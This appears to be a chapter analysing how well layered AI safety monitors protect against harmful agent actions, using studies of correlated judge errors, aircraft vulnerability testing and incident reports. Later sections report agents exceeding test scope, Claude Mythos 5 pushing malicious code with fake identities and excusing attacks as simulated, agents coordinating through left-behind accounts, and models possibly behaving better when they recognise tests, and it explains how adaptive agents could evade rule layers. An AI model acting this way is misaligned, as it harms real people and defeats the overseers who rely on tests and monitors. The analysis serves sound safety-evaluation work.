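The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers know in advance which of an agent's actions a safety layer should stop. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran five layers on the same 1,119 actions. Two AI judges protected about as well as 1.3 independent layers, while one judge and a set of fixed rules protected about as well as two independent layers. Studies of larger groups of AI models also find that their mistakes overlap heavily. Less evidence exists about fixed rules, and it comes with several conditions.

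### One rule layer and four judges

Each test case was an action an agent might propose, such as a command that deletes files or sends out credentials. Of these actions, 560 were labeled as ones to block, 379 as harmless and 180 as deserving only a warning.

The rule layer used no AI and compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns. The four judges were general-purpose models (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) that read the action. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Yang counted a miss whenever a layer allowed one of the 560 actions or only warned about it.

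Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1% of the time. Both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%, so it and Opus would both miss about 1.4% of actions if their misses were independent. Both missed 7 actions, or 1.3%. These figures count a referral to a human as a stop.

On the same count, the correlation φ between two judges' misses ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and between the rule layer's misses and a judge's from −0.04 to 0.04. Yang compares the judges with an earlier study of seven layers around a single chat model, where φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a revised version of that study, found a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguards. No pair of layers clearly exceeded that, so the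 layers may not cause the correlation.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus it is 0.105, so

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.3

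Two independent layers would score 2, and two equally good layers that missed exactly the same actions would score 1. The payroll company's monitor and reviewer each missed 10% of harmful actions, and 5% got past both, so they also score 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, the geometric mean is 0.119 and the score is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.1. A score slightly above 2 means the layers failed together slightly less often than independence predicts, which can happen by chance.

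Yang's score measures how much the layers overlap, but it is a poor measure of how many harmful actions they stop. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions score 2 but together let a quarter through, while two layers that miss the same 1% score only 1 and are far safer. A company should judge its stack by the joint miss rate and use the score to see how much protection it loses to overlap.

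| Stack | Missed of 560, if a referral is a miss | Equivalent layers | Missed of 560, if a referral is a stop | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 5–49 | 1.21–1.57 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 26 | 1.47 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 5 | 1.79 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 2–10 | 1.80–2.13 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 2 | 2.25 |

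If referrals count as misses, the rule layer paired with any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. If referrals count as stops, the four judges together missed fewer actions than three of the four rule-and-judge pairs did.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together scored 1.26 when referrals were counted as misses, no better than two Claude models.

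### What one more layer adds

Yang also measured the effect of adding another layer to a stack of three judges. Four judges make four possible stacks of three. With referrals counted as misses, these stacks let through 98 actions in total, counting an action once for each stack that missed it.

Adding the rule layer stopped 86 of the 98 actions that three judges missed, or 88%. It stops 86% of all 560 actions when it works alone, so it did about as well as one would expect of an independent layer. Adding the fourth judge stopped only 22 of the 98, or 22%, although the judges stop an average of 87% when they work alone, because the fourth judge misses most of the same actions as the other three.

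Improving a layer can also add no protection. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered that layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the layer still stopped 86 of the 98 actions, because the judges were already catching what the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of actions on its own still stopped 9 of the 98.

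A vendor offering the payroll company a new monitor will probably quote the monitor's miss rate when used alone. The company would learn more by running the monitor on the harmful test actions that the company's existing layers let through.

A test of stacked layers would also need to count false alarms, because when any layer can stop an action, each new layer may interrupt more harmless ones. On the 379 harmless actions, Sonnet raised 4 false alarms, Opus 16 and Haiku 18. A stack of all three would interrupt between 18 and 38 harmless actions, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

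### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer's developers had tuned it on 300 of the test actions and patched it after seeing some of another 630. In each of those sets, it missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked. The remaining 189 actions involved cloud services, databases and other areas the standard rules were not written for. Of the 87 it should have blocked there, it missed 46, or 52.9%. Even if its failures are unrelated to a judge's, such a layer lets through about half of what the judge misses.

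The evidence for independence is also weaker on these unfamiliar actions. With referrals counted as misses, the rule layer's pairs with the judges scored 1.75 to 2.05, but the layers were so unequal that even complete overlap would have scored 1.54 to 1.73. With only 87 actions, Yang could not distinguish the rule pairs from the judge pairs, and the difference is clear only when he pools all three sets.

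Every layer missed most of the 558 dangerous commands in a set from another research team. The rule layer missed 431, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, and those of any two judges were 11–19% of the way. Much of the overlap between the rule layer and the judges seems to come from commands that were hard for every layer. A payroll company that tested its layers on easy cases could therefore find them close to independent, then see them fail together on harder ones.

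### Referrals to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human, while each of the other layers referred between 2 and 17. If a referral counts as a stop, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate judge and missed 1.4% of the actions. Counting referrals as misses raises that figure to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed depending on whether referrals counted as stops. Counting them as stops favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to stop 21 actions that the three Claude judges had let through, but 8 of those were only referrals.

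Yang had no human layer, so its results can't show which count is right. The actual miss rate would lie between the two and depend on the reviewer. If the payroll company's reviewer wrongly approved one in five of the referred actions, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer would together miss the 8 actions GPT-5.5 let through and about 9 of the 47 it referred, for a combined miss rate of 3.1%. If nobody read the referrals and the agent went ahead after an hour without an answer, the miss rate would be 9.8%.

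### Independence was not established

A correlation near zero in a sample does not prove that two layers are independent. Yang planned a stricter test, which a pair passed only if the data showed that a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two in either direction. None of the rule layer's four pairs with the judges passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a drop to about a third of the odds to a tenfold increase, because only two actions got past both layers.

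All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it because a pair of judges that clearly failed together also passed. He concludes that he detected no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but did not show that they are independent.

The judges also changed during the study. In 50 of 112 batches, Opus 4.8 answered requests meant for Opus 5, and in 36 of those the only sign was the model name recorded with each response. Opus 4.8 judged 68% of the unfamiliar actions, compared with 44% and 30% of those in the other two sets. The payroll company could face the same problem if it tested a monitor once and the provider later switched the model behind it.

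Miss rates varied more than overlap. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 in one collection of verdicts and 21 in another. When Yang repeated the study with fixed model versions and counted referrals as misses, the overlap scores were 1.20 to 1.37 for pairs of judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rule layer paired with a judge, close to the original ranges. A company could therefore put somewhat more trust in the finding that judges overlap than in any one judge's miss rate.

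### Nine judges, about two votes

Larger panels of judges show the same overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent voters the panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

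k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges give 90% of the nine-judge result.

The panel decided by majority vote, but in most safety stacks any one layer can stop an action, so the stack fails only when every layer is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Applying Yang's formula to Kohli's figures shows that the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

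Agreement between the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. An analyst who treated nine approvals as near-certain proof that an action was safe could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different panel, where ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges on a general set of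 comparisons and 2.9 on a set about safety.

People's errors may overlap less than AI models' errors do. Using the same 100 answers per question, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on three sets of language questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison may favour people, because their own majority vote defined the correct answers. It still suggests that the payroll company's human reviewer could add more to an AI monitor than a second AI monitor would, though neither Kohli nor Yang tested a human paired with an AI model.

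It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from hard cases. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would achieve. Yang measured difficulty by how many other layers missed an action, and estimates of how much it contributed to the judges' excess joint misses ranged from 32% to 62%. The questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for AI models.

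The judges had error rates of 28–36% on Kohli's questions, which were much harder for them than Yang's actions and did not involve agents. The figure of 2.2 should not be used for a stack of monitors without a separate test.

### Do better models share more mistakes?

If monitors' misses overlapped more as models improved, a company could lower each monitor's miss rate and still gain less from using several. Two studies from 2025 suggest this may be happening.

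In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
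| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Much of the agreement therefore also occurs between models with no obvious connection.

These percentages matter to a company that treats disagreement between monitors as a warning. If two monitors misunderstand what a command does but describe it differently, a person can see that at least one is wrong, but if they misunderstand it in the same way, their descriptions match and the company gets no such warning. The percentages cannot be used as joint miss rates because they do not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time.

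Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

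In one experiment, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test). Kim and colleagues found the same inflation, which occurs because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking.

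This could make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose the payroll company has 1,000 harmful test actions and uses an AI model to label them. The monitor misses 100, the labelling model labels 100 as harmless, and 50 are in both groups. The company then sees 900 actions labelled harmful, of which the monitor missed 50, and calculates a miss rate of 5.6% instead of 10%. If the two models' mistakes were independent, only 10 actions would be in both groups, and the company would calculate the correct 10%. Shared mistakes make a stack weaker, and they are also the mistakes most likely to be missing from the company's records.

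The evidence on better models is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues studied AI-written programs across twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles, and found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The strong models avoided simple errors that many weaker ones shared. But the failures of all kinds of programs overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which is worrying for safety layers that matter most in unusual situations.

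The studies measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Kim et al. and Goel et al. compared answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira et al. compared which tests a program failed. None tested monitors of agent actions, and the two studies from 2025 used models that companies have since replaced. Goel et al. also note that they found correlations and did not establish causes.

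### Is a second layer still worth having?

In Nogueira and colleagues' study, individual programs passed every test for their problem 88% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Voting between programs from the strongest pair of models reached 97%, but the better of those two models reached 98% alone. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best judge at 71.8%, and it trailed the best judge by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on two other sets of language questions.

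A company can rely on the best model only if it knows which one that is. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the worst group of three voting programs failed 419 of the million tests, while the worst single program failed 10,469. Voting protected against an unlucky choice of program even though the programs often failed together. The payroll company might reasonably run two monitors for the same reason, as long as it does not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss.

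Rewording a monitor's instructions is easy, but it's probably not a good way to create a second monitor. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of three programs with different prompt styles achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would give, compared with 41% for groups with the same style. Using different models helped much more.

Layers can also share a weakness without failing the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Test results alone would have overstated how much these programs differed.

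### Mixing layers against an agent that adapts

Nobody tried to get past the layers in Yang's study. Yang warns that a score near 2 gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that every layer misses. Fixed rules are especially vulnerable because someone who knows them can avoid them. If the agent avoided the rules and its actions were otherwise no harder to judge, the rate at which the rule layer and Opus both miss an action would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, the miss rate of Opus alone.

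Mixing different kinds of layer can help against deliberate attacks. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) reports that no combination of twelve AI monitors was both safe and usable against every attack tested, but adding a rule engine that checked a company's own records achieved both for those attacks. How often two monitors failed together on ordinary cases barely predicted how often attacks got past both (rank correlation 0.135). Whether the monitors relied on the same source predicted this much better (0.746).

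For the payroll company, this favours a rule that checks facts over one that searches the agent's commands for suspicious words. For example, a program could compare the amount and account number of each payment with the personnel department's list before the payment goes out. The agent's description of the payment would not affect the result, provided the agent could not edit the list.

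## Where would the probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

Aircraft engineers have spent decades shooting at fuel tanks, engines and whole airframes to find the probabilities they use in their formulas. An AI company can run far more tests at far lower cost. But an agent, unlike a fuel tank, may work out that it is being tested and behave differently.

### From test panels to whole aircraft

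Engineers test small pieces of an aircraft before larger ones. *Live Fire Test Programs of the Three Services*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1993 review of aircraft vulnerability assessment, describes the Army's plan for the RAH-66 Comanche helicopter. Testers would fire first at samples of material, then at single components such as a rotor blade, then at working subsystems. They would shoot at a complete helicopter only if the earlier results showed a need. These tests supply values for P(k|h), the chance that a component fails if hit. Engineers use models to estimate it for the many combinations of weapon, angle and component that they don't have time to test.

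Testers can also use a model to predict the result before they fire. *Live Fire Test & Evaluation*, from the Pentagon test office's report on fiscal year 2003, describes explosive tests against a Soviet-built missile launcher. The testers used a model's predictions to decide how far away to set off the first charges, then revised the predictions based on the damage.

The payroll company could do the same with its monitor and reviewer by writing down, before the test, how many harmful test actions it expects to get past both. If many more do, its model of how the two work together is wrong, even if both original miss rates are right.

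Since the 1980s, US law has required live fire tests, which use real munitions. The 1993 review committee read the law as requiring tests of a complete aircraft carrying its own munitions, unless the Secretary of Defense granted a waiver, but the services thought testing parts was enough. None of the services had asked for a waiver, partly because they feared it would count against their programmes.

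The Navy told the committee that shooting at a complete aircraft might reveal unexpected reactions, or damage in one part that worsens damage in another. But each test is very expensive, may destroy the aircraft, and adds little statistical evidence. The tests also come late; the Comanche's live fire tests, for example, would have finished after the Army had ordered 72 helicopters, about 15% of the planned total.

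### What the 1993 review concluded

The committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* says that aircraft programmes need both models and live fire tests, in a mix that depends on the aircraft. The committee found that designers could rely on models more than before, but that neither the models nor their data justified "a total dependence" on modelling. Tests should therefore check the models and add to the data. The committee also responded to the complaint that full-scale tests come too late to change a design. It argued that a test that finds no major weakness still helps the people deciding whether to buy the aircraft, and that a major weakness is worth correcting even at that late stage.

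The committee found serious gaps in the inputs. Analysts and testers had left out the bombs and missiles an aircraft carries, although these may be among the largest contributors to its vulnerability. They may also shield other components, so leaving them out could make the vulnerability estimate too high or too low. The payroll company would make a similar mistake if it tested its agent without the email account and credentials the agent will have at work.

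Tests could also use the wrong weapon. The committee thought that some aircraft would probably face deadlier weapons than their designers had planned for. It wanted designers to forecast which weapons an enemy would have when the aircraft entered service, plan for those, and review the forecast at each major decision.

Combat data could have corrected some of these errors, but the military recorded it poorly. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials told the committee that the normal reporting systems had not captured the right data and that units had destroyed valuable records on schedule. Teams sent to collect the data had met strong resistance when they tried to enter the war zone. Some aircraft have hardly any record. In 2003, for example, the Pentagon had little combat data and no test data on how the CH-53E helicopter would withstand small and medium-sized munitions.

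An AI company can copy all its layers of containment and test the copy thousands of times, while the Navy worried about the cost of shooting at one aircraft. But the company's records of real incidents have the same gap as combat records.

### The planes that did not come back

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald studied damage to bombers for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The only planes available for inspection were those that had returned, so every hit on them was one the plane had survived.

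In one of Wald's worked examples, 400 planes go on a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The remaining 20 do not return. The survivors took 102 hits, none fatal, so an analyst who looked only at them would estimate P(K|H) as zero.

Wald got a better answer by using the number of missing planes. He assumed that every hit was equally dangerous and that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, so 80 planes took at least one hit. If each hit has a 14.9% chance of downing a plane, the first hit brings down about 12 of the 80 and leaves 68. Of those, 32 return home and 36 take a second hit, which brings down about 5 more. Continuing through the fifth hit gives 20 losses in total, and only 14.9% fits the counts.

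The location of the holes is misleading in the same way. Suppose 400 aircraft like the earlier one, with a cockpit, fuel tank and engine, each take one random hit.

| Where the hit lands | Aircraft hit | Aircraft lost | Aircraft that return with a hole there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fuel tank | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Engine | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The engine takes 15% of the hits but has only 7% of the holes in the returning aircraft, and the cockpit has none. A designer who armoured the areas with the most holes would protect the parts that need it least.

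Records of AI incidents have the same bias, because they contain only what someone detected. Suppose the payroll company's log contains 20 harmful actions, 18 crude and 2 subtle. If its layers detect 90% of crude actions and 10% of subtle ones, the agent took 20 of each. Subtle actions were half of the harmful actions it took, but they make up a tenth of the log. The company needs to know its detection rates to make this correction, and it could estimate them by planting harmful test actions and counting how many reach the log.

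Wald also knew how many planes had taken off, and therefore how many were missing, whereas an AI company does not know how many incidents it has failed to detect. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based part of its confidence in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). Those weeks are evidence of safety only to the extent that somebody would have noticed an incident.

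A break-in can easily go unnoticed, even in a search for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the four break-ins discussed earlier. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests that had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

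Ecologists estimate the total number of cases, including those that two searches both missed, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of cases found in both. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents and its wider scan found four, including those three, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. But the method assumes that the searches are independent. Both scans relied on AI to judge transcripts, so the same incident could have been wrongly judged harmless in both. The estimate would then be too low.

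### Three million trials or nine hundred

Even a clean record from a perfect detector leaves some uncertainty. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the payroll company would need about three million harmful test actions, with none getting past the whole stack. The approximation is poor with very few trials, but the exact formula still works. For an aircraft that survives three shots out of three, it gives a P(K|H) that could be as high as 63%.

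Three million trials might be feasible if every layer were software. If the stack includes a human reviewer who spends a minute on each action, the trials would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Multiplying the bounds for separate layers seems to reduce the number of trials needed. The company tests each of three layers 300 times without a miss, which gives an upper bound of 1% on each layer's miss rate. Multiplying the three bounds (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) gives one in a million from a total of 900 trials.

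| Trials, with no failures | Assumption about the layers | Upper bound on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 of the whole stack | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 300 of each of three layers | Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 300 of each of three layers | None | 1 in 300 |

The last row follows because an action that gets past the whole stack must get past every layer, so the chance of a miss in each of the 900 trials was at least the chance of a joint miss. If the trials used 900 different actions, the bound is 3/900, or 1 in 300. The further reduction to one in a million comes from assuming that the layers' misses are independent.

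Apart from the assumption of independence, the statistics are sound. If the layers were independent, multiplying three upper bounds would be cautious, and a more exact calculation would give about 1 in 27 million. But even a small departure from independence can make the estimate far too low. If each layer misses 1% of actions and 1% of those misses have a cause common to all three layers, the joint miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate of 1 in a million. The 900 trials cannot rule this out, because they produced no misses whose overlap could be measured.

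Tests of real stacks support much weaker claims than one in a million. Yang's full stack of a rule layer and four judges let through 2 of 560 actions, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to about 1.1%.

The company can save some of the reviewer's time without assuming independence by having the reviewer read only the harmful actions that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 300 of 3,000 harmful actions and the reviewer catches all 300. The upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate for those actions is 1%, so the joint miss rate is at most about 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, which is the same as 3/3,000. The reviewer reads a tenth as many actions, but the company still has to produce all 3,000.

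The 3/n rule is also valid only if every trial gives the agent a real chance to fail. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. An agent without access to an outside system can't break into one, even if it would do so given the chance.

### Rates from a test that went wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the test 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond the test's scope in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no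 evidence of harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is consistent, by the 3/n rule, with a rate as high as about 7% for the five models combined, and with a much higher rate for any one model.

Using the 21% as P(attempt) in the payroll company's chain would be a mistake. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without exceeding its scope. That probably raised the rate, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the error. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and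 used accounts it had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

Whether the agents believed their targets were real also matters. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the people were simulated, its behaviour in the test might be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

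In the same investigation, AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This suggests that the model's belief that it was in a simulation was more an excuse for the attacks than a cause of them. Another possibility is that the model did not believe what it was told, since the replay was in fact a simulation. But its statements that real people would be harmed are evidence against this, at least if they reflected the beliefs it was acting on. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

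### Better behaved, or better at recognising tests?

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate.

The answer could make a large difference to the risk in use. Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of test runs and a newer one in 5%. These invented figures fit two explanations:

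| The newer model | If training improved it | If it recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs it recognises and behaves well in | 0% | 75% |
| Attack rate in other runs | 5% | 20% |
| Attack rate measured in tests | 5% | 5% |
| Attack rate in use, if it never suspects a test | 5% | 20% |

In the second case, the newer model is as dangerous as the older one, but the test understates its attack rate by a factor of four. Even three million trials would not correct this error, because they would only measure the same 5% more precisely.

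The company could look separately at the runs in which the model did not mention a test. The attack rate in those runs should still be about 5% if training caused the difference, and about 20% if recognising the test did. This check works only if the model mentions every test it recognises. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

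Even the measured rate does not always fall with newer models, so the payroll company should not assume that an upgrade will lower it. In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in scenarios where another AI model simulated the result of every action. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A full simulation is safe and repeatable, but it gives a model more opportunity to notice that something is artificial.

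Aircraft testers face a much milder version of this problem. A prototype may differ too much from the production aircraft to represent it, as the 1993 committee noted about the F-22, but engineers can measure the differences. They don't have to consider whether the prototype would behave better because it was being tested.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to assess the overall risk from misalignment in the company's models by breaking it into claims and rating each one in words. For example, it rates undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that something would prevent catastrophic harm. Overall, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low",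 as ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

The two claims resemble P(H) and 1 − P(K|H), but they can't be multiplied until someone assigns numbers to them. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" to prevent harm leaves a 25% to 45% chance of failure, the product ranges from 0.25% to 2.25%. These ranges are invented, but readers who fully agreed with the assessment could easily be that far apart.

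The rating of "very unlikely" also depends on how independent its four supporting arguments are. These are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training methods Anthropic actually used, and its tests of the current models. Anthropic considers each argument alone to make hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each cut the odds to a third, four independent arguments would cut them to 1/81 of their starting value. But if all four depended on tests that the models had recognised, together they might lower the odds little more than one would. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had disagreed mainly about test awareness in its March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

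In October, METR reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that Anthropic is right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

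An assessment that relies on an AI's limited capabilities can quickly become outdated. METR's view is like judging an aircraft safe for now because the enemy's weapons are weak, which is less reassuring than judging it safe because the aircraft is strong. The 1993 committee's advice to plan for future weapons applies even more strongly to AI, since a new model can arrive within months and an aircraft may stay in service for decades.

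Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside analyst working from the public version would therefore probably underestimate the monitoring layer's miss rate.
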